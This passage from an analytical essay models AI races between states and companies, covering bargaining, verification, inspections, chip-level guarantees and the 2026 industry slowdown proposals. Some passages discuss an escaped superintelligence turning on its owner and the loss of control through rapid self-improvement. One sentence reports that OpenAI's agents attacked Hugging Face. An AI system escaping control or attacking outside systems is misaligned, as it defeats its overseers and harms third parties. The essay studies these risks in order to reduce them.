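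Actions are more convincing than words if a bluffing state would be unwilling to take them. In a military crisis, such actions include mobilising troops and signing alliances, which can make war more likely. Similarly, in AI, a state could prove its strength by deploying powerful systems early, but this would speed up the race. It could prove that its fear was real by holding back its own developers, but if the rival was not persuaded, the state would have lost ground for nothing.

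### Prizes that are hard to divide

So far we have assumed that the two sides could split the prize in any proportion. This is reasonable for money, medicines and access to AI services, but less so for military supremacy. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, a 54% share of it might mean nothing. The only possible results might be that A has it, B has it or nobody does.

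Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without going to war. When leaders could not divide a prize, domestic politics was often the obstacle. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Probably nobody considered having the candidates alternate, since the public would never have accepted it.

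In principle, a lottery would work for superintelligence too. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk of disaster, and state A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while state B puts its own at 0.5. Both would prefer a safe draw that gave A a 54% chance of being the only one to build superintelligence. But the loser would then have to stand aside while its rival became all-powerful. Side payments have the same weakness, because a state that could overpower everyone could stop paying. These commitment problems make superintelligence harder to divide than its physical nature would suggest.

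Joint ownership might avoid this if neither state could use the system without the other. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to share one powerful AI system. If they could not agree on what it should do, each might prefer to build its own, and they would be racing again. The paper therefore proposes research on AI designs that are easier to own jointly. Such a design would help the two nations share control, but they would still have to bargain over the system's instructions, with the same reasons to hide what they would accept.

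Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed another kind of side payment. A coalition of democracies would gain military superiority through AI and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hopes that eventually even the coalition's adversaries would do better by giving up the competition and taking the benefits. The coalition would share the wealth but keep its military superiority. An adversary might accept if it expected to lose anyway and trusted the coalition to treat it well, but one that thought it had an even chance of winning would ask for more than a share of the wealth.

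The two states could also agree that neither will build superintelligence, which would leave nothing to divide. The appeal of this agreement depends on how much better victory would be than each state's current position. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures the value of victory relative to what a state gets by cooperating, which counts as 1. Victory is worth little more than 1 to a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 to a state that values each further gain in territory and resources as much as the last. The paper assumes a value of at most 1.5 as a reasonable balance between the two. With a danger of at least 10%, a state would then need odds of about three to one in its favour before breaking the agreement seemed worthwhile. If the danger is 10%, a state that valued victory at 2 would break the agreement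 if it thought its chance of winning was above 56%, and a state that valued it at 10 would need only an 11% chance. An agreement not to build is therefore easiest between states that are content with what they have.

### Would a state that believed the danger stop by itself?

Some writers think governments need much less bargaining than this, because a state that understood superintelligence would not want to race for it. The case for an American race rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

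One danger is war, because a country would have good reason to attack a rival's data centres if the rival was close to building a superintelligence that could disable its nuclear deterrent. An American project could avoid this only if its adversaries had not noticed the danger, if it could hide its progress, or if its adversaries thought they were winning. If they had not noticed the danger, there would be no rival to race against. If they thought they were winning, the race would be too close to leave either side time for precautions. Such a large project would be hard to keep secret, and if spies got in, the adversary might copy the work and keep up.

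The project could also lose control of what it built. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its owner as much as anyone else if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman add that the AI could gain a decisive lead only by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders would give the few people in charge enormous power over their fellow citizens, and could end the democracy that the project was meant to defend. That danger may not deter the people who expect to be in charge.

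For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman model the race as a stag hunt (or "trust dilemma") rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough to justify holding back.

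Those payoffs assume that a state gains very little by racing alone. In another of their examples, which doesn't assume this, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries 20%, so the United States builds, even though it understands the danger and wants above all to survive. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. If the United States also wanted supremacy, even that might not be enough, and the game could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

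In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, used the phrase "suicide race" in response to a call for a large American government AI project. In *The Hopium Wars* he explains that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides lose a suicide race if either one finishes it. He expects developers to build AI that matches people at essentially every mental task before anyone knows how to control it. It would therefore be in each government's own interest to forbid its companies to build such systems until they could prove them safe, just as governments require proof that drugs and aircraft are safe without waiting for other countries to do the same.

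Tegmark also thinks that "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, could provide nearly everything that people want from the technology, including new medicines and cleaner energy. In his view, two countries that both developed it would gain more than either could by dominating the other. If he is right, a government would give up little by stopping and would not need a treaty first. The United States and China could later coordinate their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

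*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that would harm every state equally, whoever caused it. Each state would suffer the same harm whether it won or lost the race, so the harm doesn't affect its decision. It compares only victory with defeat, and therefore races. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the shared risk of extinction in such a race as a "cost of doing business".

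The risk of disaster drops out of a state's decision only if it is about the same whether or not the state joins the race. Suppose that two states racing each other run a 40% risk of disaster, while one developing AI alone takes more care and runs a risk of only 5%. Suppose also that victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0.5 and disaster 0, and that each state has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.75 on average if no disaster occurs, so its expected value is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Leaving the field to the rival has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so the state does better to stop, even alone. If the race carried a risk of only 20%, racing would be worth 0.60 and the state would race. It would also race at any risk short of certainty if it thought defeat was worth nothing. A state that believes in the danger will therefore stop alone only if it also believes that its withdrawal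 would make disaster less likely and that defeat would be tolerable.

The cancellation also applies only when a state decides alone. If both states stopped together, the danger would disappear, so the result does not rule out a bargain between them.

Roussel and colleagues' model allows for more of these possibilities. Each state either pauses or races, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, as Tegmark recommends. If they fear it less, each may pause only when it trusts the other to do so, as Katzke and Futerman expect. The leading state may also pause while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. If neither fears catastrophe enough, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. All four outcomes are possible with the same actual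 danger, because the outcome depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be.

History gives some support to both sides. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the Cold War as a warning that governments may risk annihilation to avoid defeat. It notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Kennedy took that risk, but the American and Soviet governments also ended the crisis by negotiating. Both knew from Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do, while leaders deciding about superintelligence have no comparable event to learn from.

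### Leaders who doubt the danger

A leader who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to follow either Tegmark or Katzke and Futerman. If two such leaders have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, no deal is acceptable to both. A leader who takes the danger very seriously can behave the same way if he believes that only the rival's AI would be unsafe. In a winner-takes-all race, he already counts the rival's victory as worth nothing, so the prospect that it would also be a disaster does not lower the value he places on racing.

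If both leaders think like this, they need 0.6 and 0.5 of the prize. That adds up to more than the whole, so they cannot agree, however dangerous the race really is. Each would welcome strict limits on the other's AI but see no need for limits on their own. This could realistically happen, because even people who accept the danger disagree about who could handle it. Tegmark writes that Amodei and other supporters of an American lead agree with him that superhuman AI could take over, but expect to keep control of their own.

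Public statements from Washington fit this pattern fairly well. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026, Rendall and colleagues report, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. According to the New York Times article they cite, he also thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Taken at face value, these remarks suggest that both men rate America's chances highly, believe the prize goes to the winner and have little fear of American AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning about China, made the same month, also implies that losing would be worth almost nothing.

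Chinese officials have spoken more about shared risk. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition over AI and compared it to driving, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Critics of a pause point instead to Chinese companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. That plan is evidence of one company's ambitions, which Chinese leaders might support or restrain.

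These speeches are not reliable evidence of what the speakers believe. An American president who was privately worried would still have reason to sound confident, because showing fear could leave him with worse terms. A Chinese leader who wanted to catch up would have reason to call for caution, because a slower race would help. Each government can therefore explain away what the other says. It would learn more if its rival held back a leading developer and visibly hurt its own interests by doing so.

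## Why an agreement may not hold

Rivals who agree on a limit may each gain by secretly breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both would break it. But developers and states compete repeatedly, and one that discovers a violation can respond by dropping its own restraint. Fear of this response may keep both sides to the agreement, provided they can detect violations soon enough.

### When a limit enforces itself

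Let *T* be what a side gets each month by cheating alone, *R* what it gets while both keep the limit, and *P* what it gets while both race. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, these were 5, 3 and 1. Each side values next month's payoff at δ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Both sides start by keeping the limit, but once either discovers a violation, both race from then on. The detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery, is *k* months.

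A side that always keeps the limit gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on, which is worth (*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good if

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so the limit holds as long as violations are detected within six months. If the payoff from cheating is 12 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.82, and violations must be detected within one month.

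Faster AI progress makes the condition harder to meet. It raises *T* because a month's head start is worth more. It also raises the monthly chance that someone gains an irreversible lead, after which there is no future cooperation to lose. If that chance is 10%, a side that would otherwise use a δ of 0.9 should use 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Discount factor | Longest tolerable lag if cheating pays 5 | Longest tolerable lag if cheating pays 12 |
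|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 0.90 | 6 months | 1 month |
| 0.81 | 3 months | None |

In a stag hunt, a party that cheats alone does worse than it would if everyone kept to the limit, so the limit holds however long cheating takes to discover. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for developers who can race or keep to a safe pace. If racing is dangerous enough, they can sustain the safe pace no matter how long a violation stays hidden, but if the danger is low enough, they cannot sustain it even when violations are discovered very quickly. At intermediate levels of danger, quicker discovery helps, so developers may benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems, watch their unreleased work. However, racing also remains a stable outcome at every level of danger, so developers may never adopt a limit that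 could have lasted.

The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Neither advances its AI, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. One that cheated after two years would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more computing power for the same task. The leader therefore has to monitor the follower more closely over time, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

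Gan's test case is "Plan A", a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any of these figures. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and changing its assumptions would change the dates. But any pause that lets computing power grow makes a later violation faster. A pause that also limited the supply of chips would lose less of its safety margin.

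### When the balance of power is about to change

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that rivals with no secrets from each other can still fail to keep a bargain when one of them is about to become much stronger.

Suppose two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. State B has an even chance of winning today, so it could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year from fighting now. But next year state A's chance of winning will rise to 80%. From then on, A could expect 0.64 a year from fighting and would accept no less, which would leave B with at most 0.36. If B cares enough about later years, it would rather fight now, even if A offered it everything this year.

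Both would be better off if A could commit to giving B 0.45 a year for good. A would keep 0.55, compared with the 0.40 it can expect from a war today. But once A was stronger it could demand more, and B knows this. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70%, B could still expect 0.44 a year in peace and would not attack. For patient states, the threshold for attacking is a rise of *d*/(1 − *d*) in A's chance of winning, where *d* is the share that war destroys. Here the threshold is 25 percentage points.

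An agreement can itself cause such a shift. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where territory was also a source of military strength. A state that gives up a defensible mountain range may soon have to give up more. Small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the odds only slightly, but a large change can. An AI agreement that let one state finish a system its rival could not match would cause a large change, even if its terms were generous. An agreement that held the leader back while the follower caught up would shift the odds toward the follower, so the leader might refuse it.

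Better information about a rival does not always make agreement easier. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and as it learned more it became more willing to fight him. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote shortly before the war that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A government that discovered its rival was determined to dominate the world through AI might react the same way.

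A rising state can reassure its rival by limiting its own future power. States have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to avoid wars, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why they do not always do this. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be a bargain of this kind, but it would reassure a rival only if the rival could see that nobody was building it.

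### How inspections can make a state less safe

Rivals might keep an agreement alive by letting in enough inspectors to discover violations quickly, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that inspections thorough enough to prove a state is not arming may also reveal how to defeat that state.

In the model, one state might arm, and another, the monitor, might respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. In each period, the monitor either takes one of these actions or offers terms. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the terms. If it accepts, it can still pay to arm in secret, with some chance of success. The monitor learns of a successful attempt at once, but detects a failed one only with some probability. Opening up to inspection raises that probability, but it also improves the monitor's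 prospects in a war or an arms race.

Without an agreement, the first state stays closed and tries to arm, and the monitor may respond. An agreement saves both of them these costs, and the monitor can use the saving to reward compliance. Let *S* be the saving, *c* the cost of trying to arm, λ the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ the chance that the monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt, and *G* what the arming state gains by succeeding compared with what it gets if punished. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the state will comply if

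(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *c*

The left-hand side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the temptation is 4, and the monitor must detect at least one unsuccessful attempt in three. If the chance doubles to 20%, the temptation rises to 9, and the monitor must detect at least seven in eight.

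When spies and satellites can detect enough, the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to allow them. If inspections carried no military risk, the states could always reach an agreement, even if one could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect inspections, the monitoring state would discover cheating immediately and be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Fast AI progress alone therefore does not rule out an agreement if each side can watch the other closely enough.

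But opening up usually carries a risk. Suppose inspections able to detect more than half of unsuccessful attempts would reveal so much that the monitor would rather attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible if the monitor needs to detect one in three, but not if it needs to detect seven in eight. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

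Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The places inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security organisation that concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

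Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections because its military stocks were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty, who headed the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed the shortages.

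The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty when they tried to ban intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty used a narrower method, in which inspectors watched one production site with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A similar problem had arisen with missiles in fixed silos. A proposal to limit them failed in 1964, when neither side could check it from above, and satellites later made such a limit possible.

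The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure doesn't show what share of failures to agree were caused by fear of inspections, and other obstacles, including domestic politics, may also have mattered. The evidence is strongest where the terms of inspection changed and an agreement followed, as with the 1987 treaty. Coe and Vaynman suggest that trusted third parties, better sensors and more open societies could make agreements easier, though the Iraq case already involved a third party, the United Nations.

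### What inspectors could check in AI

A large data centre is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, but the same chips can serve civilian customers or train a dangerous system. Inspectors would therefore need to know both where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start on the first task at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. New chips could also report their locations by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, but this would require better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the most advanced chips and there are therefore fewer places to watch.

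It is harder to check that nobody is carrying out a banned training run. A data centre could record what its chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work on computers both sides trust. An agreement could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow outside one, enough to send text to users but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code, much as the missile sensor worked without revealing designs.

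States might also want to test each other's models. Secure areas on chips could run a test that both sides had approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other, and inspectors could confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. But the tests are still too crude to establish many of the properties that matter. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would help with almost any agreement, and governments have long experience with both.

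Most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart are still fairly optimistic, because physical access can often replace missing technology. But Coe and Vaynman's problem is worst when inspectors have physical access. An inspector with unrestricted access to a data centre could learn how a rival trains its models and where an attack on the building would do the most damage. Until the less intrusive methods are ready, states might have to choose between accepting these risks and relying on an agreement they cannot check.

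The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover training runs as large as those used for systems already in use when the draft appeared.

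Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which can make AI more capable without more computing power. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research restrictions. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

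Scher and colleagues believe these measures would have worked technically if governments had adopted them when the proposal was written, but they see too little political will. They also acknowledge serious drawbacks. The treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets. Limits on operations would need revision as algorithms improved, and each revision would have to be negotiated. But the draft's strictness would give others more time to notice cheating than a looser agreement would, because a state far below the dangerous level has further to go before it benefits from cheating.

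### Could anyone check human review?

None of these methods directly measures human oversight. Chip counts and records of computing work show what machines did, but not whether a person understood a proposed action before approving it. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult even to monitor everything deployed AI systems do, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. To check human review, inspectors would also need information about the people involved.

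Firms hold some of that information, for example in the code-review records that He and colleagues analysed. An inspector with the same access could check whether a firm still required approvals, how many people it employed to give them and how many decisions each person handled. These checks would show a large decline in review, but not whether reviewers had stopped paying attention.

A regulator can measure the quality of review only by testing it. It could slip dangerous requests in among ordinary ones without warning, as Anthropic did with its testers, and set a minimum score. The test would be fair only if the dangerous requests resembled the firm's real work, so the regulator would need to know that work well. A government can demand this of a company within its borders if it still has the power to regulate that company. A foreign government would have to ask for access that the company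 would probably refuse even to its customers.

Armies are a much harder case. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. To tell which kind a drone is, inspectors would have to examine its software, its communications and the procedures of the unit that operates it. These are among the things an enemy would most like to know. An army can also drop a requirement for approval much faster than it can build a missile. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors must therefore detect nearly every violation, and the inspections this requires are especially dangerous. Peacetime inspections would also be weak evidence of how an army would act in a war, when waiting for approval could get people killed.

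States that want to protect human review may therefore have to limit something else they can count. Capping the computing power available to an AI system might slow the growth in what it does to a pace people can follow. People would then still be able to review what the system does, but the cap would not ensure that they did so.

### Building the rules into chips

Inspections could be less intrusive if the chips themselves enforced the rules. A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" is a second processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that can prove what the chip has been doing or block uses the parties have banned. It would show compliance without revealing other secrets. By blocking violations before they began, it could also remove the gain from cheating instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

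Both sides would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that rivals could design it together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only when both processors gave the same answer. Duplicating the parts might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

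The factories would need constant supervision too. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one from a faulty batch of 1,000. The report therefore recommends several independent layers of checks. Governments would also have to register and monitor the powerful chips they already own, which lack the device.

Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready differ. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The technology's designers have said it might take several years. A device good enough for a company's own records might be ready much sooner than one that two hostile governments would trust. Even a perfect device could confirm only that a system had waited for human approval, and would provide no information about the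 person who gave it.

### Sabotage and self-restraint

States could also threaten each other's AI projects instead of making an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect sabotage. Rivals could begin with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, attack its data centres. They argued that no state would seek such dominance if it expected this response.

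Such a threat doesn't depend on anyone's promise, and Powell's argument explains why it could be believable, because a state that expects to lose nearly all its power has good reason to act first. The same reasoning shows a danger. Threatening an attack that destroys less is more believable, but states would also find more occasions to carry it out. In the earlier example, war destroyed 20% of what was in dispute, and B would attack only to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If sabotage destroyed only 5%, by Powell's formula B would have reason to use it to prevent a shift of just over 5 points.

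Experts disagree about how likely governments are to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says that Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict much more likely than other researchers do. A government might not attack because it fears nuclear war or doesn't notice the rival's progress in time. Gan notes that other researchers have warned that new technology could make deterrence temporary.

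The threat of sabotage also makes states less willing to accept inspection. A state that expects an attack on its data centres will not want to show rivals where they are and how they work, just as Saddam Hussein did not want to show his palaces. The threat is meant to deter a bid for dominance, so it offers little protection against a gradual loss of human review. If two states each removed some human approvals every year and remained evenly matched, neither would have a reason to attack the other.

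Patell and Guest consider the opposite approach, in which the leading state reassures its rivals. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Its rivals would have reason to doubt a promise, because the advantage from such AI could outweigh any penalty for breaking the promise, and the government that made it might change its aims or lose office.

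A state cannot prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount and break its word later. It gains even more than a peaceful state does if its rivals hold off attacking. Public promises are somewhat better because breaking them damages a state's reputation, but a state that dominated all others might not care. If the United States put up a deposit that it would lose by breaking its promise, it would have a material reason to keep the promise. But to reassure rivals who believed it wanted world domination, the deposit would have to be worth more to it than domination.

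Stronger restraint would make the threatened actions impossible, for example through AI systems that always refused to help with them. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse so reliably, and rivals would have to check every powerful system, including any they had not heard about. Even a system that refused to design weapons could help with research that later led to them, or build a successor that did not refuse.

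Patell and Guest think that fully reassuring rivals is very difficult if the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Rivals will probably be less sure. They may doubt that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, or expect to catch up later. In that case, several imperfect measures, such as regular diplomacy and published rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, might make war less likely without removing all suspicion.

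A state could go further and stop developing more powerful AI for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind takes a year to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Either period could give the other government time to pause too, but is too short to wait out a government that has decided to race.

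### Sharing with those who are behind

Inspection may even provoke a race near the end, because a state that learns its rival is about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore recommends combining verification with a way to share the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in the game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to what their opponents had just done. A game cannot reproduce the pressures on a government, but this result suggests that being behind can itself make people take more risks.

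In principle, sharing the benefits can stop a race without anyone verifying what the laggard does. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could maintain a safety level of only 0.4 when enmity, *e*, was 0.5. If it shares enough of the benefits to bring *e* down to 0.2, it can raise its safety level to 1. The laggard now expects a payoff of 0.8 from standing aside and slightly less from undercutting the leader, so it stands aside even if nobody inspects its laboratories.

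Sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect. If the leader's help halves its lead to 0.1 and *e* stays at 0.5, the safety level it can maintain drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The laggard is less desperate but has a better chance of winning. Sharing it can also weaken a later agreement. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Medicines, income and access to finished AI services are safer to share than chips or training methods, although a rival that wants military security may not accept them as a substitute.

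The laggard also has to trust the leader to keep sharing benefits. Regular deliveries help because the laggard can see whether each one arrives and return to the race if they stop. But it cannot see what the leader is holding back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers binding commitments to share benefits technically infeasible for now and suggests looser ones. A looser commitment may be enough while the laggard can still catch up, but not once the leader has built superintelligence.

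## Agreements among AI companies

Companies should find it easier than states to keep an agreement, because a court can make a company pay damages for breaking a contract. But the leading American AI developers have no known contract to limit their race, and antitrust law may forbid them to sign one. They have relied on promises each made alone and, since July 2026, on public statements that they would like to slow down together.

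### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause, announcing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

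If two developers both followed OpenAI's clause, neither could start a race to the bottom, because each could lower its safeguards only after the other had. But a third developer without such a rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. The clause might discourage that developer from cutting its safeguards, since it could expect OpenAI to respond. However, OpenAI alone decides whether the clause's conditions are met.

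When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outgrew its safety procedures. It removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's caution now depends on its lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Even a careful rival can release Anthropic from pausing by being close behind, whereas OpenAI's clause releases it from its safeguards only if a rival is careless. Rivals are usually close behind. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were "rarely more than a few months apart", as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports.

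Each company could rewrite its own policy without asking anyone, because neither policy was a contract with a rival. The promises were therefore easy to make, but competitors had little assurance that they would last.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement did not commit their employers to anything, but it is useful evidence about the race because people inside the companies described the same pressure that Critch's fictional directors faced.

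On 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

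The plan had three steps:

- Each company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

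Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considered them essential to checking any later agreement on pace, and warned that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" without government support.

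Three rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. But a few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

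Of the four, only Altman made a specific promise. On the evaluators, he wrote that "we will do the same", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces. Nobody named a speed or a date. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent some misuse, but companies could still use the new systems internally to build more powerful ones.

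Even full agreement among American companies might not have gained the extra year or two that Amodei wanted before AI reached critical levels of ability. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. By his figures, then, an American agreement could provide about a year at most, unless export controls on chips lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

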